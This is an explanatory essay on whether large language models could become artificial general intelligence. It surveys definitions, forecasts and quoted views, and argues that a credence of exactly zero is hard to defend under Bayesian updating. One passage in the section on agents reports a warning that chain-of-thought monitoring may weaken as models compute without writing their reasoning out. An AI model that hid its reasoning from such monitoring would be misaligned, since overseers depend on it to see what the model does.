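# Could today's large language models become artificial general intelligence? How to judge the question, and why a probability of zero is hard to defend

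## What language models are and what is claimed about their future

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether language models could become AGI. Some prominent scientists rule it out, others expect it within a few years, and the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had already happened. Much of the dispute is about what counts as "the language model", so it helps to know roughly how developers build one and what they attach to it.

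### How developers build a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and give each one a number, so any text can be turned into a sequence of numbers.

Training consists mostly of next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a real text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The training program then looks up the actual next token and computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "Paris", the penalty is about 0.1. If the model had given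 "Paris" a probability of only 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and the program moves on to the next piece of text. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

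That publication is named after the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer performs an operation called attention, which computes how much weight each token should give to each earlier token and mixes in information from them accordingly. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", information from "trophy" can be added to the numbers for "it". Each layer also transforms every list separately. After the last layer, the transformer uses the list at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

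The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which developers run this procedure over most of the text they can collect. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that the training text came to about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

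Developers therefore train the base model further. In instruction training, they show it requests paired with good answers and adjust it using judgments from people (and increasingly from other AI systems) about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, many of which a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the outputs that led to success more likely. Once training ends, the developers freeze the weights, so a model in use does not learn from its conversations as a person does. They can train a new version later.

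### From a model to an agent

To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called "autoregressive" because each new token depends on the ones before it.

A language model's earlier output becomes input for what it writes next, so it can do better on a hard problem if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models more likely to produce chains of thought that end in correct answers, and call the resulting systems reasoning models. Researchers can also read the chain of thought to monitor what a model is doing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that this monitoring may work less well in future because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out (Business Today,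 *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, November 2026).

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program, which engineers call the harness, checks the model's output for requests, such as to search the web or run code. It carries out each request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, in a loop that can go on for hours. Memory often works in a similar way. The program stores notes from earlier sessions and inserts them into later ones, without changing the model's weights. Brockman stressed the importance of these additions in an interview of 1 April 2026 with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that over the past couple of years the work had come to involve the harness as well as the model.

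The word "language" also describes these models less accurately than it once did. A transformer can process an image once software has cut it into patches and turned each patch into a list of numbers, and it can process sound in much the same way. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's speech and image generation use the same GPT architecture as its text models. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, belonged to a different line of technology, and the company shut it down to concentrate its computing power on GPT.

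### AGI and credence

AGI usually means roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, not just one such as chess or translation. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, thinks of it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. LeCun dislikes the term because he considers human intelligence quite specialised, and says "human-level intelligence" instead. The next section compares definitions, which differ in important ways.

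A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that a usually punctual friend will arrive on time is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag of eight red balls and two white ones. If the friend arrives late, that does not show that the credence was mistaken, because a credence of 0.8 leaves a 0.2 chance of lateness.

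### Those who say no

The best-known denial comes from LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company knew how to build AGI. LeCun replied on 8 January at the CES technology fair. He said there was "absolutely no way" that "autoregressive LLMs, the type that we know today" would reach human intelligence, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*.

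Yann LeCun has made the point many times, in varying words. In 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models were "missing essential components" on the way to human-level intelligence. In May 2025 he said that the field would not get there "by just scaling up LLMs" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). On 1 April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also reports his forecast for AI of every kind, that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path. By July he was presenting language models as a dead end at the RAISE conference, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).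 His main objection is that such models don't understand the physical world. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company that has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, so he has a stake in the answer, as his opponents do.

LeCun held to his view in the last months of 2026. In November Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered on 22 November that machines still could not drive a car in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours, and that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) mentions no independent check of the proof. A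 week later *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, presented as recent a clip in which LeCun says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The clip is probably old, since Gamble had quoted almost the same words in *AI for the Real World* by June.

Few other public figures are as categorical. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the field for more than two decades, often appears alongside LeCun in press coverage. According to R&D World, he described language models as "deeply flawed imitators" in a keynote at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, and said that predicting sequences is "just one of the things the mind does". He objects to using a language model as the whole design, favours hybrid systems made of different parts, and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. These views don't amount to saying that language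 models could never become AGI. Some academic papers do conclude that human-level AI of this kind is impossible, and they offer proofs, which a later section tests.

### Those who say yes

Brockman took the opposite view in an interview published the same day as LeCun's lecture at Brown. Speaking about how far text models can go, he told Kantrowitz, "we have definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI." Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one line of technology, he replied "absolutely, yes" and explained that in this field one has to make a bet. These answers are in some tension, because calling the choice a bet implies that it could turn out to be wrong.

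That spring he also described himself as "70 to 80% there", as R&D World reported. The figure was how much of the distance to AGI he thought the technology had covered, not a probability, and he called it "extremely clear" that the rest would follow within a couple of years. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the company defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

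Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had by then said that AGI existed. His standard was modest, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at "0%", according to R&D World. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has defended the present design by comparing next-token prediction to biological evolution, a simple rule that produces great complexity at a large enough scale.

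### Those who say "in part"

Many researchers hold that language models are one ingredient of AGI. Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, defends this position in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026). According to Chang, three views dominate the debate. The first is that present architectures may need only more computation, data and refinement. The second keeps the same models and relies on longer chains of thought and reinforcement learning. The third, LeCun's, is that the foundation itself must change, and systems must learn from simulated or physical environments. Chang accepts that language models alone are insufficient but considers them necessary, writing that the path to AGI runs "through LLMs, not around them". In his view, they supply a store of patterns but lack a layer above them that selects the relevant patterns, checks the reasoning,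 keeps a record of commitments and decides when to withhold an answer.

Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in 2025 that the years 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Hassabis also thinks that scaling language models is not enough and that further breakthroughs are needed. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Yet his forecasts have moved closer. He spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and of two to three in October 2026.

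### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Hassabis's position is consistent. "Scaling alone will not do it" means only that more computation and data, with nothing else changed, will not produce AGI. It leaves open what happens when engineers change something else, so a person can be sure that scaling alone will fail and still have a high credence in AGI from a system built around a language model.

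"It is very unlikely" expresses a low credence, perhaps 0.05 or 0.001, that AGI will come from language models. Someone who says this admits that it might happen, and it is reasonable to ask them for the number.

The claim that large language models cannot become artificial general intelligence is stronger than the claim that scaling alone will not get them there, because it rules out every method, however long people try. The stronger claim follows from the weaker one only if no addition could supply what is missing and leave a system that still counts as a language model.

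News reports easily confuse these statements. In December 2026 the Vietnamese business site CafeF covered the LeCun clip under a headline saying, in effect, that language models will never match human intelligence. But the body of the article, *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, says that matching it will be hard for them if they learn only from writing, and that more text and larger models will not be enough.

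LeCun's statements also differ in strength. His May 2025 remark about "just scaling up LLMs" concerns only scaling. His remark about training on text alone is narrower still, because leading models already train on images and sound. The phrase "missing essential components" allows for someone adding them. His statement at CES comes closest to "it cannot happen", but he limited it to "the type that we know today". It is unclear from that statement whether a 2026 agent, with its tools, stored memory and image input, still belongs to that type.

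## Stating the question precisely enough to give it a probability

Two people who agree on every fact about language models can still give very different probabilities that they will become AGI. One may be thinking of ChatGPT as it is now, and the other of a system that engineers will build around a later model. A probability has a clear meaning only once the speaker has specified what still counts as a language model, what counts as AGI, and by when AGI has to exist.

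The date is the easiest part of the question to specify. A later deadline can raise the probability but can't lower it, because anything that exists by 2030 will also have existed by 2040. The most generous deadline is "ever", and people who say "never" have to argue against that one.

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data also reach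 different conclusions.

### What still counts as a language model

Reading A, the existing model, is the claim that one of today's language models, with its weights unchanged, is or could count as AGI. Testing alone could settle it. The claim includes "could count" because a model may already have abilities that nobody has yet found the right prompt to bring out.

Reading B, the scaled-up model, is the claim that today's design and training methods could produce AGI with more computation and data. The model may process images and sound, since present models already do.

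Reading C, the extended model, is the claim that a system with a language model at its core, plus added parts such as memory, tools or continued learning, could be AGI. The agents of 2026 fall under this reading because their harness gives them tools and stored notes. One workable way to limit the phrase "at its core" is to imagine removing the language model. If the rest of the system would keep most of its general ability, the language model was not the core.

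Suppose that reading B includes the case in which no further computation turns out to be necessary, and that reading C includes the case in which no added parts are. Then reading B is true whenever reading A is, and reading C is true whenever reading B is. With the definition of AGI and the deadline held constant, it follows that

P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C).

P(B) cannot be lower than P(A), because it equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true and A is false, and that probability cannot be negative. For example, someone might give reading A a probability of 0.02, then add a further 0.08 for the chance that more computation would be enough and a further 0.30 for the chance that only added parts would be enough. That person's probabilities are 0.02 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C. Anyone who gives C a lower probability than B has either made a mistake or changed the meaning of AGI between the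 two readings.

Some researchers think reading B is unlikely and reading C is likely. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scaling a single model is not enough and that AGI will come from systems of coordinated agents. A single model, they reason, learns by minimising its average error over many tasks, so if two tasks need different parameters, training settles on a compromise that is worse at both. A system that sends each task to a specialist avoids this. In their formulas, the single model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of dimensions in the whole input. With specialists, the exponent is −1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the hardest single task. To halve its error, a single model with D = 20 would need about a million times as many examples (2 to the power of 20), while specialists with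 d = 5 would need 32 times as many.

The size of that gap comes from Liao and colleagues' assumptions that the system almost never sends a task to the wrong specialist and that the single model learns nothing about how the tasks differ. But a large network can identify the task from the prompt and process it accordingly, and many current models (called mixture-of-experts models) contain their own learned router. The argument gives some reason to expect more from C than from B, but it does not show that B is false.

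### Four ways to define AGI

The computer scientist François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thinks that skill by itself proves little, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or with unlimited training data. If one person masters a new card game in 10 rounds and another reaches the same standard in 10,000, they have equal skill, but the quick learner is the more intelligent by this measure. A fair comparison must therefore control for what each learner knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. Chollet proposes tests that presuppose only what humans seem to know innately, for instance that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, and some elementary arithmetic and geometry. (His ARC-AGI puzzles, whose results come up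 later, follow this plan.)

Chollet also describes general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks, and he considers human intelligence specialised. For example, people find near-optimal solutions when looking for the shortest route through a small set of points, but do badly when looking for the longest. He therefore calls it unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense, but he accepts that engineers might in theory build a system that matches the human range of tasks and human efficiency within that range.

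Whether a language model could meet that standard depends on whether pre-training counts as experience. If it does, the model needs trillions of tokens of text and learns far less efficiently than a child. If pre-training instead corresponds to human evolution, only the examples in the prompt count as experience, and models often learn a new task from a few of those. Chollet's rules make this second view hard to use, because he says systems with more built-in knowledge than humans should not take such a test.

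In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Morris instead rated systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a Competent system must translate as well as the median translator, which is much harder than translating as well as the median person. The systems of 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

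Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also hold that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required. The weak point is the phrase "most tasks", because somebody has to choose the tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.3 on spatial ones. Its average is 0.78 if four fifths of the tasks are written, but 0.60 if half are. Dhar and colleagues also note that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google, finds that existing measures still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons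 with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as needing at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and names the required abilities in advance. It uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on human intelligence tests. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI. The paper's co-authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.

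| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57 is not a probability. Nor does it mean that 57 per cent of the work is done, since the remaining points may be much harder to get. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which the tests check with tasks such as summarising the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before. Developers get round this weakness by putting very long texts into the prompt or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions"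 and do not accept them as substitutes. They suggest a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. Such a system would fall under reading C.

Reynolds (2025) criticises the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asking whether a system that cannot retain anything new deserves credit towards general intelligence for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. However, a system with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100 with any weights and either mean, so these choices affect only how close to AGI a model appears to be before it reaches that score.

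A more serious gap is that the tests do not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of the ten-ability definition, which measures coverage of different areas, but credits it with a structure that nobody can narrow after seeing a system's results. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

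In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" must plan and carry out useful experiments, which requires motives, autonomy, an ability to learn what causes what, and a sense of when to stop gathering knowledge and start using it. Bennett criticises Chollet's measure for treating intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's performance also depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result, so the same program can succeed in one body and fail in another.

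Bennett doubts that scaling is the best route to an artificial scientist. He argues that today's models need too many examples and too much energy, and that they struggle with novelty because novel things, by definition, have few examples. He grants that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". His view fits a low probability for reading B by 2035 and a high one for reading B with no deadline.

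### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already are AGI. This is reading A. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, judged by the standard of ordinary people. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four worked together, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the kind a Turing test examines. (In an experiment of March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time.) The middle tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make either. They hold that leading models meet the lower two tiers and that people aren't required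 to do more to count as generally intelligent.

They also reject other requirements, and philosophers quoted and disputed their reasons in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. According to the commentary, a body is unnecessary because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Goals of one's own are unnecessary because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Slow learning doesn't matter because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. That last reply depends heavily on the definition of intelligence, since Chollet would say that the one-year master is more intelligent.

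Salvaggio (2026) replied within days in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objecting that the commentary relies on functionalism, the view that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks like a thinking person's work, so he considers it circular to treat that likeness as evidence of thought. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference.

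The charge of circularity is strongest for conversation, where the only test is whether the model resembles a person. It is weaker for mathematical proofs and computer programs, which people can check without considering whether they look human. Salvaggio himself grants that code either runs or doesn't. He disputes whether a model thinks, and a definition of AGI based on performance leaves that question open.

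Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a related point under the Daily Nous article. A look-up table large enough to store an answer for every possible input could pass any test that uses a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that knowledge of how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. Daniel Story raised the more damaging objection that the commentary first requires a system to handle nearly every cognitive task that people can, then dismisses the demand for tasks that involve movement as human-centred bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises the commentary for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Remembering last week's conversation is surely a cognitive task that humans can do, and GPT-5 had scored zero on that ability four months earlier. The commentary makes a good case that current models meet a lenient definition,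 but a poor case that they meet the definition it begins with.

Brockman's claim in September that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra restarted the dispute. Two weeks later, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in *Scientific American*, reported conflicting views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the early language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats how well it does them as a separate matter. By that standard, Astra could not have been the first AGI. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, denies that today's machines qualify. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

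Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI research when most of the field thought it eccentric, has worked with Astra. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Taken literally, the first remark is hardly an objection, because a system that could do whatever an expert does, but faster, would meet most definitions of human-level AI. The remark about creativity is a stronger objection if AGI means something like Bennett's artificial scientist. The three men use "AGI" for different abilities and don't dispute any measurement of Astra, so more test results would not settle their disagreement.

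### Nine versions of the question

The table below combines the three readings with three definitions. The lenient definition follows the *Nature* commentary. The middle one adds full marks on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the demanding one also adds the independent research that Bennett describes. The probability can only stay equal or rise from top to bottom, and can only stay equal or fall from left to right because each definition includes the requirements of the one before. For readings B and C, the events in the cells must also happen by the chosen date.

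| | Lenient: output as broad and competent as an ordinary person's | Middle: also full marks on all ten abilities | Demanding: also adapts and does research as generally as a human scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading A, the existing model** | A model in use today does well across conversation, mathematics, science, practical reasoning and creative work. | A model in use today gets full marks with frozen weights. This is possible only if text in the prompt may count as long-term memory. | A model in use today, with frozen weights and no added parts, can choose research questions, design experiments and learn from the results. |
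| **Reading B, the scaled-up model** | The same, for a present model or a larger one trained in the same way. | More computation and data close the gaps in vision, speed and memory without a separate memory system. | More computation and data alone produce a model that pursues its own research and copes with real novelty. |
| **Reading C, the extended model** | The same, for a model with or without tools and stored notes. | A model with added parts, such as a module that goes on learning, gets full marks. | An agent built around a language model runs research projects for long periods, learning as it goes, without people setting its goals. |

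Chen and his co-authors say the claim in the top left cell is already true. Much of the confident denial is about the top right cell or the one below it. A person could consistently give the top left cell a probability of 0.9 and the top right cell one of 0.001. So two people who expect the same things to happen can still disagree, one saying "LLMs are AGI" and the other "LLMs will never be AGI."

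### When zero is true by definition

Some combinations of definitions make the probability exactly zero. If "language model" means a program that reads and writes only text and learns nothing after training, and AGI must be able to see, hear and permanently store new memories, then no language model can be AGI. This conclusion follows from the definitions alone, so no experiment could overturn it.

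But this zero can't be used to predict what laboratories will build. Someone who defines a telephone as a device with a cord can prove in the same way that nobody will ever carry a telephone in a pocket. Laboratories have already gone beyond text, and several are working on continual learning. If one of them adds lasting memory to a model in 2032 and the result gets full marks on all ten abilities, someone using the strict definition can say that it is no longer a language model. That may be correct by definition, but people who had relied on the zero to plan for 2032 would have been badly misled.

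Arguments of this kind are easy to miss when the definition is unstated. Will Conner, another commenter on the Daily Nous article, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. If that is right, he wrote, language models are incapable of general intelligence even in principle. His conclusion also requires the premise that no system with a language model at its core could ever form goals. That premise can be made true by definition, but then the conclusion covers only the systems that fit the definition. Otherwise it is a claim about what engineers can build, which needs evidence and could turn out to be false.

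People can also be certain of success because of how they define AGI. If mastering language is enough, as Agüera y Arcas proposes, the probability is already close to 1, but that doesn't help anyone predict whether a machine will soon be able to run a laboratory. It is useful to ask people on either side what a company would have to build before they admitted being wrong, because anyone who answers that nothing could count is defending a definition.

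### What depends on the answer

Many people care about this question because they want to know how soon any kind of AGI might arrive. They often reason that language models can't become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a basic approach as new as the transformer once was) and must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but disputes that it must therefore be far away.

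Alexander asks how big an advance AI research would need to reach AGI. LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so on his view the field needs an advance about as big as the 2017 transformer. The field might instead need an advance as big as modern deep learning, which dates from 2010. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer had gone nine years without a successor and deep learning sixteen, so his median estimates are nine more years for the first kind of advance and sixteen for the second.

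His estimates of the shorter waits follow from the same rule. If people ask the question at a random moment in a paradigm's lifetime, there is a one in four chance that at least three quarters of that lifetime is already over. If nine years have passed, that would leave at most three. In general, after t years without a successor, the chance that one arrives within the next r years is r/(t + r). With t = 16, this reaches 25 per cent at about 5.3 years, which Alexander rounds to five. He concludes that even people who insist that a new paradigm is needed should see a 25 per cent chance of one arriving within three to five years.

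The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that a successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a successor to deep learning more than 48. It also treats the present as a random moment, although people are asking this question because language models have recently become so successful. Alexander's list of past discoveries can also be used to estimate how often advances occur. It has two of the size he means between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and 2026, deep learning and the transformer. If such advances arrive at random at a steady rate of two in 59 years, the chance of another is about 10 per cent within three years and 16 per cent within five. Alexander would reply that the field now has many more researchers, that AI systems will soon help them, and that waits should if anything be shorter than Lindy's Law implies. This is plausible, but two events are too few to establish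 a rate, let alone to show that it is rising.

A bigger weakness is that the 25 per cent refers to any paradigm as important as the transformer, while AGI needs one that supplies whatever is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that such an advance had a 0.4 chance of being enough and developers had a 0.5 chance of scaling it up in time. The probability of AGI by this route would then be 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.05. Alexander argues that scaling would be quick, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the computing power now exists. He may be right, though a laboratory would first have to recognise the new idea and invest in it. But the transformer's importance became obvious only some years after 2017, so its successor may already exist in a paper that few people have noticed.

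Alexander also predicts that if scaling stalls, laboratories will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, find one that works, and continue at the old pace. He gives little evidence for this. The prediction assumes that one of the existing proposals is good enough, which LeCun hopes to show with his new company but has not yet shown.

Even so, showing that language models won't become AGI doesn't show that AGI is a long way off. If the probability were 0.05 instead of 0.25, AGI within a few years would be unlikely, but governments still couldn't ignore it. Someone certain that reading B is false would have good reason to doubt the investments that LeCun criticised at Brown University. But to conclude that AGI is decades away, they would need a separate argument about how long new paradigms take to arrive.

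## What a probability of zero commits you to

Once people agree on a reading, a definition and a deadline, each of them can assign the claim a probability. Let H be the claim that a scaled-up model (reading B) will get full marks on all ten abilities by 2040. One sceptic might give H a probability of one in a thousand, another one in a million, and a third exactly zero. All three would bet against H today. But if evidence for H accumulates, the first two will eventually change their minds, while the third never will.

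### Why evidence cannot move a zero

Bayes' theorem gives the standard rule for revising a credence in H when new evidence E arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the credence before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and P(H | E) is the credence a person should have afterwards. If P(H) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0, so the new credence is also 0 as long as P(E) is above zero. That 0 becomes P(H) for the next piece of evidence, and the result is 0 again.

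The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same rule as a procedure. A person who learns E lowers their credence in every possibility that E rules out to 0, then multiplies their credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. Surprising evidence makes this factor large. In 1919, for example, astronomers observed during an eclipse that the sun's mass bends light, as Einstein had predicted. A physicist who had thought this bending very unlikely, and who gave general relativity a small credence, should have raised that credence a great deal, but a credence of 0 would have stayed at 0 however large the factor was.

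The calculation is easier with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Suppose that larger models, with no added parts, close the gap in vision, then in speed, and then in long-term memory. If each of these results is ten times as probable when H is true as when it is false, and the three are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,000.

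| Starting credence | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One in a thousand | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |

A credence of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. Three results that together multiply those odds by 1,000 raise them to about 53 to 1, or 98 per cent. Someone who started at one in a million would still think H very improbable after the same three results, but three more of the same strength would bring them to about 50 per cent.

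The 98 per cent figure depends heavily on the three results being independent. If they all came from one new training method, the second and third might add little to the first, and the person who started at 5 per cent should end up much closer to 34 per cent than to 98. Real evidence about AI is often correlated like this, so it is a mistake to multiply likelihood ratios from a dozen similar benchmarks as if they were independent.

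A person with a credence of zero has to find another explanation for every piece of evidence, such as that the developers trained on the test questions or that the examiners were too lenient. Any one of these explanations might be right, but the person must prefer such an explanation however many results come in and however strained it becomes. If someone gives zero credence to a coin having two heads, and it then lands heads 20 times in a row, they must conclude that they have seen a coincidence with a probability of about one in a million. Someone who had started with a credence of one in a thousand would now be 99.9 per cent sure that the coin has two heads.

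It is also hard to see how observation could bring anyone to a credence of zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this with the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a credence of 0.5 sits at 0, a credence of one in a thousand at about −3, and a credence of zero at minus infinity. A result that is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false moves a person up by 1, and a result with the opposite ratio moves them down by 1. If someone starts at 0.5 and watches language models fail a hundred independent tests of that strength, their credence falls to about 1 divided by 10 to the power of 100, which is still above zero. A hundred equally strong successes would bring it back to 0.5.

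An observation can lower a credence in H to exactly zero only if it could not have occurred if H were true. If no such model exists when 2040 ends, H is false and everyone can lower their credence to zero. A valid proof that H is impossible would have the same effect, and some researchers claim to have one.

The same applies to certainty of success. A credence of 1 in H means a credence of 0 that H is false, so no amount of stalled progress could change either. If Brockman meant literally that his company had "definitively answered" whether text models would lead to AGI, he left himself no way to learn that they won't.

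### Cromwell's rule and regularity

*Cromwell's Law*, on the University of Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's rule that nobody should give an event a probability of 0 unless logic shows it to be false, or 1 unless logic shows it to be true. Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

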